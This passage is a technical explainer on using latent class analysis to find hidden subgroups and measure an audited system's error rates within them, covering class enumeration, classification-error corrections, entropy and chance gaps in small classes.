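In Wang and colleagues' data, this problem grows quickly with the number of classes. They asked 567 people registering for a conference for women and gender minorities in physics which of 13 sources of support they had used. For each number of classes, they tried 200 random starts and ran the 100 most promising to the end. For four or more classes, they repeated the search with 2,000 starts and 500 full runs. The table counts only the runs that converged on a solution.

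| Classes | Best log-likelihood | Gain from the last class added | Converged runs reaching the best solution, first search | Larger search | People in the smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3,647.7 | 192.5 | 96 of 98 | | 148 |
| 3 | −3,596.9 | 50.7 | 81 of 85 | | 130 |
| 4 | −3,576.7 | 20.2 | 18 of 40 | 39 of 113 | 101 |
| 5 | −3,558.8 | 17.9 | 1 of 37 | 9 of 87 | 20 |
| 6 | −3,542.5 | 16.3 | 4 of 31 | 10 of 53 | 18 |
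| 7 | −3,526.6 | 15.9 | 1 of 24 | 1 of 41 | 17 |

With two or three classes, nearly every run that converged found the same best solution. With four to seven, fewer than half did, even in the larger search. For seven classes, the larger search found a better solution than the first, and its smallest class had 17 people instead of 10. As in the first search, only one run reached the best solution, so there may be a better one. Wang and colleagues thought the larger search had probably found the right solutions because the best log-likelihoods varied less. That is hard to accept for seven classes, but it doesn't affect their conclusions because they chose the three-class model.

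Some published analyses use far fewer random starts. *Disentangling food addiction–related symptom profiles in anorexia nervosa* used 10, which could be plenty for a simple model. But if only one start in ten leads to the best solution, ten starts will miss it 35% of the time, and if only one in a hundred does, 90% of the time. An auditor looking for small groups will often fit models with many classes, which need the most thorough search.

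### Swapped labels

The class names are arbitrary. Running the algorithm from a different starting point may produce the same solution with A and B swapped, and the log-likelihood will be identical. This is called label switching. With four classes, there are 24 possible orderings.

Label switching is harmless in a single solution, because the auditor names the classes based on their profiles, but it distorts results averaged over repeated fits. Suppose the audited system misses 30% of ill patients in class B and 10% in class A, a gap of 20 points. If the labels swap in half of the refits, the average gap is zero.

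Software can usually match the classes by comparing their members or profiles if the solutions are similar. In *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, Ingrid Wurpts and Christian Geiser generated data from known classes and tried to recover them. Simple label switching was rare because they started the algorithm from the true values. But in 8.9% of their original datasets, the estimated classes differed so much from the true ones that a matching program could not pair them.

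### When several solutions fit equally well

A model is identifiable if only one set of shares and profiles, apart from swapped labels, can produce a given table of answers. Suppose the auditor in the two-class example had asked only about renting and insurance, and found that 26% of people rent, 15% are uninsured and 6.6% are uninsured renters. The original classes, with B making up a tenth of the population, produce these figures, but so do two classes of equal size. In one of these, 44% rent and 30% are uninsured, and in the other, 8% rent and everyone is insured. However many people answered those two questions, the auditor could not tell whether the disadvantaged class is a tenth of the population or half of it.

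Counting parameters catches many of these cases. Two yes/no indicators give three free proportions, while a two-class model needs five parameters. Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, used five yes/no indicators, which give 31 free proportions, and ruled out a six-class model because it would need 35 parameters. Passing this check isn't always enough. A three-class model with four yes/no indicators needs 14 parameters for 15 free proportions, but Wurpts and Geiser left this combination out of their simulations because it is generally not identifiable.

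In the full two-class example, the model has seven parameters and the table has seven free proportions. The auditor can estimate the classes but can't test them. The model would match the table perfectly even if its assumptions were false, as long as some pair of classes could produce the same proportions. The auditor needs more indicators to test the fit. With three classes and six yes/no indicators, for instance, the model has 20 parameters and the table has 63 free proportions, which leaves 43 degrees of freedom for the test.

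### Deciding whether another class is worth having

The best log-likelihood cannot fall when the auditor adds a class, because the larger model can always copy the smaller one. Analysts therefore use criteria that charge for each extra parameter. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + p \ln n$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of people, and lower values are better. With six yes/no indicators, one more class adds seven parameters: six attribute probabilities and a class share. In a sample of 2,000 people, each parameter adds $\ln 2000$, or about 7.6, to the penalty, so the extra class adds about 53.2. The log-likelihood must rise by more than half of that, about 26.6, for the larger model to have the lower BIC.

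The sample-size adjusted BIC replaces $n$ with $(n+2)/24$, which lowers the required gain in this example to 15.5. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of two points per parameter regardless of sample size, so a gain of seven would be enough. The three criteria can therefore lead to different numbers of classes for the same data, and in samples of this size small classes always meet AIC's threshold more easily than BIC's.

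Two tests check whether an extra class improves the fit by more than chance would. The usual test for nested models, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution, doesn't work here because, if the extra class does not exist, its share is zero and its profile could be anything.

The bootstrap likelihood ratio test avoids this problem by using simulation. The software fits the model with the smaller number of classes and uses it to generate many artificial datasets that therefore lack the extra class. It then fits both models to each dataset and records the gain in fit. If 2% of the artificial datasets show a gain at least as large as the gain on the real data, the p-value is 0.02.

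The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test approximates the distribution of these gains mathematically, which is much faster but less dependable. Two leading programs, Mplus and LatentGOLD, compute a common version of the test differently. For one teaching dataset with nine yes/no indicators, the p-value for adding a third class was 0.15 in Mplus and below 0.001 in LatentGOLD.

In the physics data, each extra class adds 14 parameters. To justify one, BIC requires the log-likelihood to rise by 44.4, and adjusted BIC requires 22.2. The third class met both thresholds, and the fourth narrowly missed the lower one. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test also supported three classes, while the bootstrap test supported four and two stricter variants of BIC supported two. AIC requires a rise of only 14, so by the log-likelihoods in the table, every class up to the seventh would have met its threshold, including one of 17 people.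 Wang and colleagues chose three classes because several criteria agreed on that number. This is a sensible reason when the aim is to describe students, but it would be a weaker one in an audit looking for a group of 20.

### How many people it takes to find a class

Simulations can show which criteria find the right number of classes, because the researchers set that number themselves. In an influential study, Karen Nylund, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén (2007) generated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people from several models, including one with eight yes/no indicators and four equal classes. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was the most consistent method overall. In most conditions, 500 people were enough for the bootstrap test and the adjusted BIC to find the correct number of classes.

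Morovati (2014), in *The Intersection of Sample Size, Number of Indicators, and Class Enumeration*, ran similar tests with three or four classes, equal or unequal in size, and found that the adjusted BIC and the bootstrap test did best. A BIC with a heavy penalty is less likely to add false classes but more likely to miss real ones when the sample is small or the classes are hard to tell apart. How often each error occurs depends on the models that researchers choose to simulate, which probably explains why they disagree about which version of BIC to trust.

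A threshold such as 500 people is therefore not much use unless you know what the classes look like. John Dziak, Stephanie Lanza and Xianming Tan (2014) related the bootstrap test's power, its chance of detecting that a model has too few classes, to measures of how much the true model differs from the best model with one fewer class. One of these measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average drop in log-likelihood per person when the smaller model is used instead of the true one.

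In the two-class example, this loss is about 0.024 per person. With 200 people, adding the second class would therefore gain about 5, less than the 10.6 BIC requires, so BIC would usually select one class. With 500 people, the expected gain and the requirement are about equal, at just over 12. With 1,000, the gain is about 24 and the requirement is 13.8, so BIC would usually detect class B. The bootstrap test has a lower threshold, so it could detect class B in smaller samples.

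A class's distinctiveness can matter more than its size. Suppose an audit records six yes/no attributes for 2,000 people. Each attribute is true of 20% of the 1,940 people in the main class, and the other 60 people form a hidden class. If each attribute is true of 80% of the hidden class, adding that class raises the log-likelihood by about 86 on average, far above the 26.6 that BIC requires. If each attribute is true of only 50%, the average gain is about 5, and BIC would almost certainly merge the 60 people with everyone else. The auditor would need roughly 13,000 people, about 390 of them in the hidden class, for the expected gain to meet BIC's requirement. *Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* likewise found that the sample size the test needs depends mainly on the separation between classes.

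Wurpts and Geiser tested how well latent class analysis estimates classes when it is given the correct number of them. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 1,428 conditions, using 4 to 12 yes/no indicators and samples of 70 to 2,000 people. A strong indicator was true of 90% or 10% of a class, and a weak one was true of 70% or 30%. Samples of 70 were too small in virtually every condition. In some conditions with weak indicators, the researchers couldn't match the estimated classes to the true ones in up to three quarters of the datasets. Stronger indicators reduced this problem far more than larger samples did.

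Their estimates of class size were generally within 10% of the true value when there were at least 300 people and six strong or moderate indicators. They recommended against using fewer than five indicators, so the three in the two-class example would be too few for a real audit. These results are optimistic, because the algorithm started from the true values and every class made up at least 20% of the population.

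Estimates for small classes are less reliable even when the number of classes is right. *Determining the Number of Classes in Latent Class Regression Models* reports simulations in which confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should for the larger classes but performed poorly for the smaller ones. Small samples also produce more boundary estimates, where the estimated probability of an attribute in a class is exactly 0 or 1, so auditors should not take it literally if the model estimates that everyone in a class of 20 is uninsured.

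### Classes cut from a gradient

The opposite mistake is to find classes that don't exist. Disadvantage might vary continuously, with no natural groups. Suppose people are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and each person's position is their probability of renting, of speaking another language at home and of being uninsured. A person at 0.3 has a 30% chance of each. The three attributes will be correlated across the population, because people higher on the scale are more likely to have each one.

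A latent class model can reproduce this population exactly with two classes of equal size, where each attribute is true of 21% of people in one class and 79% in the other. The gradient and the two classes both predict that a quarter of people will answer yes to all three questions, a quarter will answer no to all three, and a twelfth will give each of the other six patterns, so no test based on these answers could distinguish the two models, however many people took part.

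The classes would still appear with three more indicators of the same kind. In a sample of 2,000, BIC would usually select three classes rather than two, because the third would raise the log-likelihood by about 57. The three classes would contain roughly 28%, 44% and 28% of the population, with each attribute true of about 11%, 50% and 89% of their members. An auditor might well name them "secure", "intermediate" and "precarious". A fourth class would raise the log-likelihood by less than one point on average, so BIC would not select it, and the three-class solution would look clean and well supported.

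Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale studied this problem in simulations that compared latent classes with continuous scales and with mixtures of the two. With continuous measurements, they found that 75 people per class were enough to choose the correct model in over 95% of comparisons when the classes were far apart, and that 200 were necessary when they were closer. The models can also be distinguished with yes/no answers. In either case, the analyst has to fit the rival models, because someone who only compares two, three and four classes will choose some number of classes whether or not any exist. Lubke and Neale also warn that a well-fitting set of classes may only approximate a continuous scale.

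Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, use a model that gives each person both a position on a continuous scale and a latent class. The classes can differ in how particular questions relate to the scale. Wallin and Huang still treat the classes as groups produced by the model, whose meaning needs outside evidence.

If an audited system's errors rise steadily along a gradient, the audit will still find gaps between the classes, and the average differences will be real. But an auditor could wrongly conclude that the system has a problem with a distinct "precarious" group and look for a cause specific to that group. The size of the reported gap would also depend on where the model divided the gradient. Classes that differ only in having more or less of every measured characteristic may reflect a gradient rather than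 distinct groups, so an auditor who gets them should fit a continuous model as well.

### What analysts choose in practice

Researchers often override their own criteria in published studies, usually because fewer classes are easier to interpret. In *Analyzing Multiple Social Determinants of Health Using Different Clustering Methods*, Zhang, Clay and colleagues (2024) studied 2,380 patients who had answered questions about topics such as housing, transport and insurance. BIC favoured four classes, containing 18%, 27%, 45% and 10% of the patients. The researchers thought the first two classes were similar and saw little difference in BIC between three and four classes, so they chose three, containing 31.8%, 58.2% and 10%.

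The class sizes don't fit a simple merger of two groups, which would have produced a class with 45% of the patients. Neither of the two larger classes is that size. Fitting a new model redistributes people, so some patients probably ended up with others whom the first solution had separated from them. The class with the greatest social needs still has 10% of the patients, though its members may have changed. An audit concerned with that group might reach similar results from both solutions, but one comparing the remaining patients might not.

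Unnikrishnan, Singh and Harijith (2026) had a weaker case for overriding BIC in *Latent Cardiometabolic Phenotypes and Their Sociodemographic Correlates Among US Adults*, a study of 7,733 people. They grouped people by six risk factors, such as high blood sugar and a large waist, and chose three classes even though four had a lower AIC and BIC. They called these values "slightly lower", but in their table of fit statistics the fourth class raises the log-likelihood by about 100, more than three times the 31 needed to lower BIC.

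The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the chosen model. The smallest class contains 20.4% of people in the table but 11.9% in the text, a difference of more than 600 people, and the BIC values in the table and text differ too. Readers therefore can't tell which solution the fit statistics describe.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues preferred three classes partly because that model had higher entropy, a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly a model assigns people to classes. Zhang and colleagues also cited higher entropy after their change. But a model can score well by drawing an easy distinction and ignoring everything else. Song and Hong's study is an extreme example. They analysed a million descriptions of fictional Korean people that an AI system had written for NVIDIA, using five indicators of whether each description mentioned a kind of digital activity, such as watching videos or reading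 online. The two-class model had a perfect entropy of 1.000, but its smaller class contained 41.5% of the records, the same proportion that mentioned watching videos, so the model seems to have done little more than sort the descriptions by that indicator.

Song and Hong chose four classes, the number with the best BIC, although the entropy was only 0.630. A fifth class would have contained 0.8% of the records, or about 8,000 descriptions. They rejected it because BIC became worse, only one start reached the best solution, and the five-class model mostly rearranged existing classes without adding a new combination of activities. They kept a class with 2.1% of the records, below the common 5% benchmark, because its profile was distinctive in that everyone in it listened to digital audio. They had decided before the analysis that an extra class would need to show a new combination of activities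 and that sample size or p-values alone would not justify it.

This is better practice than choosing a reason after seeing the results, though the analyst must still judge what counts as new. In an audit, the analyst also sees the gaps, and when comparing several class solutions can pick, even without meaning to, the one that makes the audited system look best or worst. Fixing the number of classes before calculating any error rates prevents this.

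### Minimum class sizes

Many analysts reject a solution if its smallest class falls below 1%, 5% or 10% of the sample. A percentage is a poor guide to how much data the class contains, since 5% of the physics sample is 28 people and 5% of Song and Hong's descriptions is 50,000. In an audit, the rule also carries the same risk as dropping rare attributes.

Howard-Kirby, Kim and colleagues say that these minimum sizes are not established and may exclude small groups of students who need particular support. They are using simulations to examine when analysts can detect such groups. Another 2026 simulation project, *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling*, shows that when the data break the model's assumption of a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the false classes that appear tend to be very small. Analysts are suspicious of small classes because these false ones are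 easily confused with real small groups.

Both projects concern growth mixture models, which group people by how repeated measurements change over time. A standard latent class model with yes/no indicators doesn't assume normality, so violations of normality can't give it false classes. Overlapping indicators still can, but we can't tell from the growth simulations whether those false classes also tend to be small.

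Rejecting a small class moves its members into larger classes, where other people's results dilute theirs. Suppose the audited system errs on 40% of a class of 60 people and on 10% of everyone else. If the auditor drops that class and all 60 join a class of 600, the combined error rate is 12.7%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to less than 3.

An auditor can avoid this by running more checks on any small class. The auditor can be more confident in the class if many random starts find it, if its profile is more than a milder or stronger version of another class, and if no pair of overlapping indicators explains it. A class that passes may still contain too few people for a useful error rate, but the auditor can report that the group exists and collect more data on it.

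## Measuring the audited system's errors in each class

Once the classes are settled, the auditor can calculate how often the audited system errs in each one. The auditor must first decide how to count people whose class membership is uncertain. In the two-class example, the true gap is 20 percentage points, but the reported gap can be 13 or 8, depending on that decision.

### Two simple ways of counting

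Suppose the system errs on 10% of class A and 30% of class B, and that within each class the risk of error does not depend on a person's answers. In the population of 10,000, the system then makes 900 errors on members of A and 300 on members of B.

Modal assignment gives this classification matrix:

| | Assigned to A | Assigned to B |
|---|---|---|
| True members of A (9,000) | 8,820 (98%) | 180 (2%) |
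| True members of B (1,000) | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) |

The group assigned to B has 660 people. The system errs on 18 of the 180 who really belong to A and 144 of the 480 who really belong to B, an overall error rate of 24.5%. In the group assigned to A, it makes 1,038 errors (882 + 156) on 9,340 people, or 11.1%. The audit would therefore report a gap of 13.4 percentage points.

The gap shrinks because each assigned group mixes members of both classes. True members of B make up 72.7% of the people assigned to B and 5.6% of those assigned to A. With two classes, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between these shares, which is 0.67 here. A larger sample wouldn't help, because three answers aren't enough to identify a person's class reliably.

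With three or more classes, mixing can also create a gap. Suppose the system errs on 10% of classes A and B and 40% of class C, and that the group assigned to B contains 900 members of B and 100 of C. The group's error rate would be 13%, so the system would seem to serve B worse than A, although it errs equally often on both.

Posterior weighting seems like an improvement because it uses the uncertainty about class membership instead of discarding it. It counts each person in every class in proportion to their posterior probability of belonging to that class. An insured renter who speaks another language at home counts as 0.32 of a person in B and 0.68 in A, and any error the system makes on them is divided the same way.

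This makes the gap smaller. Class B receives a total weight of 1,000, which is the right size, but 528 of that comes from people who belong to A. The estimated error rate is 19.4% for B and 11.2% for A, a gap of 8.3 points.

*Contributions to bias adjusted stepwise latent class modeling* (Bakk, 2015) uses an example to show why weighting people by their class probabilities misplaces more of them than modal assignment, which puts each person in their most likely class. In the example, 20 people gave the same answers, and each has a 0.8 probability of belonging to the first of two classes. Modal assignment puts all 20 in the first class and misplaces the four who belong to the second. Weighting counts each person as 0.8 in the first class and 0.2 in the second. The 16 who belong to the first class then each have 0.2 of their weight in the wrong class, and the other four each have 0.8 of theirs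 in the wrong class, which adds up to the equivalent of 6.4 misplaced people.

Some analysts instead draw each person's class at random from the posterior probabilities, repeat this several times and average the results. Bakk and Kuha (2020), in *Relating latent class membership to external variables*, point out that this works no better than modal assignment. The draws are made without using the outcome, so among people with the same answers, those on whom the system erred are no more likely to be assigned to the class with more errors.

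### Correcting for misplaced people

The auditor can estimate the amount of mixing and then undo it. Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars (2004), in *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables*, described the bias that arises when analysts fit a latent class model, assign people to classes and then treat the assignments as known. They also proposed a simple correction that uses the classification matrix.

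The auditor can estimate that matrix without knowing anyone's true class. Of the people assigned to B, 390 have a posterior probability of 0.86 of belonging to it, and 270 have a probability of 0.53. Summing these probabilities gives about 480 expected members of B. The model's estimated size for B is 1,000 people, so modal assignment correctly places about 48% of them.

Now let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the unknown numbers of errors on true members of each class. The auditor has counted 1,038 errors in the group assigned to A and 162 in the group assigned to B. If errors follow people into the assigned groups in the proportions of the matrix, then

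$$0.98\,e_A + 0.52\,e_B = 1038$$
$$0.02\,e_A + 0.48\,e_B = 162$$

Solving the two equations is the same as inverting the matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e_A \\ e_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.52 \\ 0.02 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1038 \\ 162 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 900 \\ 300 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the class sizes of 9,000 and 1,000 gives the true error rates, 10% and 30%.

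Jeroen Vermunt turned this into a weighting scheme in 2010. Each person appears once for every class, with weights from the inverted matrix. For class B, someone assigned to B has a weight of 2.13 and someone assigned to A has a weight of −0.04. The negative weight subtracts the system's errors on members of A who were assigned to B.

In small samples, the correction can subtract too much. If an audit of 1,000 people counted 104 errors among the 934 assigned to class A and two among the 66 assigned to class B, the correction would estimate that the system made −0.3 errors on class B. The correction also enlarges chance variation along with the gap, in this example by about half, so a corrected gap needs a wider confidence interval than an uncorrected one.

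To estimate a false negative rate, the auditor has to correct both the number of ill people in each class and the number of those the system missed. Suppose 10% of A and 20% of B are ill, and the system misses 10% of the ill people in A and 30% of those in B. The group assigned to B would contain 114 ill people, of whom the system misses about 31, or 27%. Correcting the counts gives 200 ill people in B, of whom the system misses 60, which is the true rate of 30%.

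Vermunt also proposed a maximum likelihood version, which fits a second latent class model in which the assigned class is an indicator with known error probabilities, and estimates only how the outcome differs between the true classes.

The two-step estimator skips the assignment. Bakk and Kuha (2017), in *Two-step estimation of models between latent classes and external variables*, first fit the latent class model without the outcome. They then hold the class shares and profiles fixed and find the outcome rates that make the full data most probable. In the example, the expected error rate for any pattern of answers is 10% plus 20 percentage points times the posterior probability of B. It is 27.2% for people with three yeses, 16.3% for insured renters who speak another language at home, and 10.1% for people with three noes. The estimator finds the two class error rates that best fit such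 differences between patterns.

The auditor can fit the classes and measure errors on different sets of people, provided the class shares and profiles are the same in both. For example, an operator might have housing, language and insurance data on 100,000 users but know the correct answers for only 2,000 of them. The auditor could fit the classes to all 100,000 and measure errors in the 2,000.

A one-step analysis would estimate the classes and error rates together. This is more efficient if every assumption holds, but it makes the errors an indicator of class membership, which is the circularity the auditor wanted to avoid. Bakk notes that it can also produce quite different classes for different outcomes, so an auditor who measured both false positives and false negatives might be comparing two sets of classes under the same names.

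### How well the estimators recover a known difference

Bakk tested the methods on simulated data with three classes and six yes/no indicators. Class separation was high when members of a class gave its typical answer to each question 90% of the time, medium at 80% and low at 70%. In one set of tests, the classes differed by 1.00 on a continuous outcome. The table shows the average estimate over 500 datasets.

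| Method | Low separation, 500 people | Low separation, 10,000 people | Medium separation, 500 people | High separation, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal assignment | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Posterior weighting | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Matrix correction of modal assignment | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum likelihood correction of modal assignment | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

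With low separation, the uncorrected methods underestimate the difference by about half, and increasing the sample from 500 people to 10,000 barely helps. The corrected methods underestimate it by 15% with 500 people and by almost nothing with 10,000. The correction is too small in small samples because the first model makes the classes look more different than they are, and so underestimates how many people it has put in the wrong class.

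An audit's outcome is usually whether an error occurred. The closest of Bakk's tests used an outcome with three categories, and its results were worse. For a true effect of 3.17 on the log-odds scale, with low separation between classes and 500 people, the average estimate was 1.14 with modal assignment and about 2.1 with the corrections. Bakk also had to leave out 63 of the 500 datasets because the corrections produced impossible results, such as negative counts.

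Bakk and Kuha ran similar simulations with the two-step estimator. It was consistently slightly more accurate than the corrections and gave usable estimates for every dataset, but it was also biased when class separation was low. In those conditions, about half of the uncertainty in its estimates came from the first step. Software that treats the class profiles as known omits this uncertainty and so overstates the precision of the estimates.

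Random draws did badly in the simulations in *Auxiliary Variables in Mixture Modeling* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2013), even with two classes of similar size. The true average outcome was 0 in one class and 0.7 in the other. With 500 people and the poorest class separation tested, the estimate for the second class was off by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.03 for the maximum likelihood correction. With 2,000 people, the error of the random draws was still 0.22, but the 95% confidence intervals were narrower, and none contained the true value.

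These studies all support correction, but they used generated data in which the outcome depended only on the true class. That assumption may fail in an audit.

### What a high entropy score can hide

The entropy score that some researchers cite when they choose the number of classes is also called relative entropy. For $n$ people and $C$ classes, with $p_{ic}$ the posterior probability that person $i$ belongs to class $c$, it is

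$$E = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{ic}\ln p_{ic}}{n \ln C}$$

The numerator adds up the uncertainty about each person's class, and the denominator is the largest value that total could have, reached when all classes are equally probable for everyone.

In the two-class example, relative entropy is 0.73, even though the model puts more than half of class B in the wrong class. The score is high mainly because most people belong to A and the model is nearly certain about many of them. For example, the 4,560 people with three noes have a posterior probability of 0.99 for A.

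Unequal class sizes raise relative entropy even before anyone answers a question. If an auditor knew only that 90% of people belong to A, they would give everyone probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and relative entropy would already be 0.53. Bakk instead measures the share of the initial uncertainty about class membership that the indicators remove. In the example this share is 0.43, which is a much better warning that class assignments are uncertain.

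Zhang and colleagues reported a relative entropy of 0.745 for their four-class solution and took this as "a high degree of certainty in class assignment". Their classes were probably clearer overall than those in the example, because the class sizes were more even, so the sizes alone would have given a score of only about 0.10. But their smallest class held 10% of the sample, the same share as class B. Relative entropy is an average over all patients, so it can't show how many of the patients in that class the model assigned to it.

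An audit should therefore report two measures of classification accuracy for each class: the share of people assigned to the class who belong to it, and the share of its members who are assigned to it. In the example, these are 73% and 48% for B. The first is easier to find; Mplus, for example, prints it as an average posterior probability for each assigned group. The auditor can calculate the second from these probabilities and the group sizes. The group assigned to B contains about 0.727 × 660 = 480 members of B, and the other group contains about 0.056 × 9,340 = 520, so 480 of the 1,000 members, or 48%, are assigned to B.

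### When the audited system uses the indicators

The corrections assume that, within a class, the system's errors are unrelated to the indicators. For example, members of class B who rent must face the same risk of an error as those who own their homes. Bakk describes this as a standard assumption and says all the corrected methods need it. It is often doubtful in an audit, because the system may use housing, language or insurance as inputs, or something closely related to them, such as an address.

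Suppose the system errs on 30% of uninsured people and 10% of insured people, and class makes no further difference. In class A 10% of people are uninsured, compared with 60% in class B, so the true error rates are 12% and 22%, a gap of 10 points. But suppose everyone whom modal assignment places in class B is uninsured. That group's error rate is then 30%, and the uncorrected gap is 18.2 points. The correction enlarges this gap to 27.1 points, as if misclassification had shrunk it. It puts the error rate for class B at 37.4%, although nobody's risk of an error is above 30%.

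The result can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the system relies on insurance records, which are often out of date for renters, and errs on half of insured renters and 10% of everyone else. The true gap is now 5.6 points, with class B worse off. Modal assignment places no insured renters in B, so the group assigned to B looks well served. The corrected gap is −12.4 points, and the audit would report that the system serves B better than A.

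| What determines the error rate | True gap | Modal assignment | Posterior weighting | Corrected modal assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 20.0 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Lack of insurance | 10.0 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Renting while insured | 5.6 | −8.3 | 5.6 | −12.4 |

Posterior weighting is the worst method in the first row but gives exactly the right answer in the other two. If the error rate depends only on the recorded answers, members of A and B with the same answers have the same risk of error. The weights therefore don't have to identify each person's class, as long as they give the right number of people with each answer pattern in each class.

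The two methods therefore suit opposite situations, and a real system may fall somewhere in between. Suppose that belonging to B and lacking insurance each add 10 points to a baseline error rate of 10%. The true gap is 15 points. Posterior weighting gives 9.1, and correcting the weighted rates with their own classification matrix gives 22.1. The true gap lies between the two estimates in this example because both causes raise the error rate in B. An auditor who has good reason to expect this pattern could report both figures as a range, though 13 points may be too wide to be of much use.

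The assumption is partly testable. In the example, insured renters who speak another language at home have a posterior probability of 0.32 for class B. Uninsured people who speak another language but don't rent have almost the same probability, 0.28. If only class matters, the two groups' error rates should also be close, at 16.3% and 15.6%. If insurance matters instead, they would be 10% and 30%. Another check is to compare the corrected modal and weighted rates, which should give the same gap, except for chance differences, when the assumption holds. For insured renters, the gap is −12.4 points with the corrected modal rates and +13.5 with the corrected weighted rates.

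Asparouhov and Muthén simulated a related violation, in which a personal characteristic affected both class membership and, directly, up to five of ten indicators. Each dataset had 2,000 people, and the characteristic's true effect on class membership was 0.5. When they ignored the direct effects, the corrected estimate of this effect was off by up to 0.25 with well-separated classes and 0.76 with poorly separated ones. Including the direct effects in the model cut the error to 0.08 or less.

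An auditor can try the same remedy and let errors depend on both class and insurance, but the model can allow for only so many indicators in this way. Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, studies gaps between groups when the analyst has only a probability of membership for each person. The data can't determine the gap if that probability depends entirely on characteristics the analyst already controls for. Posterior probabilities in a latent class model depend entirely on the indicators, so an auditor who controls for every indicator and every combination of them can't separate the effect of class from the effect of the indicators.

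Kurbucz's main example avoids this problem. American regulators check lenders for racial disparities without a record of each borrower's race, so they estimate the probability of each race from the borrower's surname and neighbourhood. They then compare borrowers with similar credit characteristics, which leaves plenty of variation in the probabilities. An auditor could do the same by forming the classes partly from attributes that the audited system does not take as inputs. Those attributes would still have to be unrelated to the system's errors within each class.

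### Hidden groups and sorted profiles

Whether an auditor should correct for classification errors depends on what the classes are meant to represent. In the lending example, each borrower has a race, even if the file doesn't record it, and the regulator wants to know how lenders treat people of that race. Some mortgage data include self-reported race, so researchers can check the probabilities against it. Modal assignment or weighting would instead measure how lenders treat people whose names and addresses suggest a certain race. To learn about the group itself, the auditor needs the correction or another method that allows for people assigned to the wrong class.

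A latent class can stand for a hidden group in the same sense. Class B might consist of recent migrants, whose status the operator doesn't record. But the latent class model can't confirm this, and usually no file exists to check it against. The auditor would need outside evidence, such as a smaller survey that records migration status and in which the groups' shares and profiles match those of the classes.

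The other possibility is that the classes are only a convenient way to sort people by their recorded attributes. In the example, modal assignment puts all uninsured renters, and only them, in B, whatever language they speak. The system errs on 24.5% of them. This rate needs no correction for misclassification, because the rule defines the group and so nobody can be in the wrong one. With eight indicators the rule would be harder to put into words, but it would still assign everyone with the same answers to the same group.

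This reading needs fewer assumptions. The error rate for uninsured renters is right whether the cause is class membership, insurance or something else, and even if the population has no natural classes. In the earlier example, the population is spread evenly along a gradient of disadvantage. If the error rate rises steadily from 10% at one end to 30% at the other, people who answered yes to at least two of the three questions have an error rate 8 points higher than the rest. The correction would give a gap of 10.4 points between two hidden groups that don't exist.

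For many audits, sorted profiles are enough. An operator who wants staff to double-check some of the system's answers needs a rule that picks out people from their records, and the uncorrected rate shows how often the system errs on those people. But the rule is specific to one class solution and may change when the model is refitted. It may also leave out most of the people the system serves badly. In this example, it leaves out 520 of the 1,000 members of B.

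The auditor should say whether each figure describes the people assigned to a class or is a corrected estimate for the class, because the two are easy to mix up in a table. If an audit listed the 660 people assigned to B next to the corrected error rate of 30%, readers would expect 198 errors among those people, but the system had made 162.

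## Gaps that arise by chance in small classes

An audit estimates each class's error rate from a sample, and in a small class a few unlucky cases can change the estimate a lot, even when the latent class model is right. This is easiest to see with the class solution held fixed, because the only uncertainty left is sampling error, the difference between the rate in the sample and the rate the auditor would find with unlimited data.

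Suppose the auditor in the two-class example has 2,000 people instead of 10,000. Modal assignment places 132 of them in class B, and the audited system errs on 24.5% of those. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ people, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error rate for class B has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. The 1,868 people assigned to class A have an error rate of 11.1% with a margin of only 1.4 points, so nearly all the uncertainty about the gap comes from class B. The gap is 13.4 points, give or take 7.5. Correcting for misclassification raises it to 20 points, give or take about 11.

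False negative rates are less certain because they are based on fewer people, only those who are ill. If 40 of the 132 people are ill and the system misses 24.5% of them, the margin of error is about 13 points. If the group assigned to A has 200 ill people and the system misses 11.1% of them, the gap is 13.4 points, the same as before, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 27. The auditor can be fairly confident that the first gap is real, but this one could be due to chance.

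### The worst of several classes

Most audits compare more than two classes, and readers tend to look at the largest gap. Suppose a system has a true false negative rate of 20% in each of six classes, and the audit includes 40 ill patients from each class. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the highest of the six exceeds the lowest by about 16 points on average. A typical audit would report a false negative rate of 28% in one class and 12% in another, even though the true rates are equal. If the auditor picked the classes with the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results, but tested them as though they had been chosen beforehand, the difference would be significant at the 5% level more than a third of the time.

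The class with the highest measured rate may have a high true rate, bad luck in the sample, or both. Choosing it because its rate is high favours bad luck, so the largest gap is biased upwards. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerate them on average, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates. For the variance of the rates, the size of the exaggeration has a simple formula:

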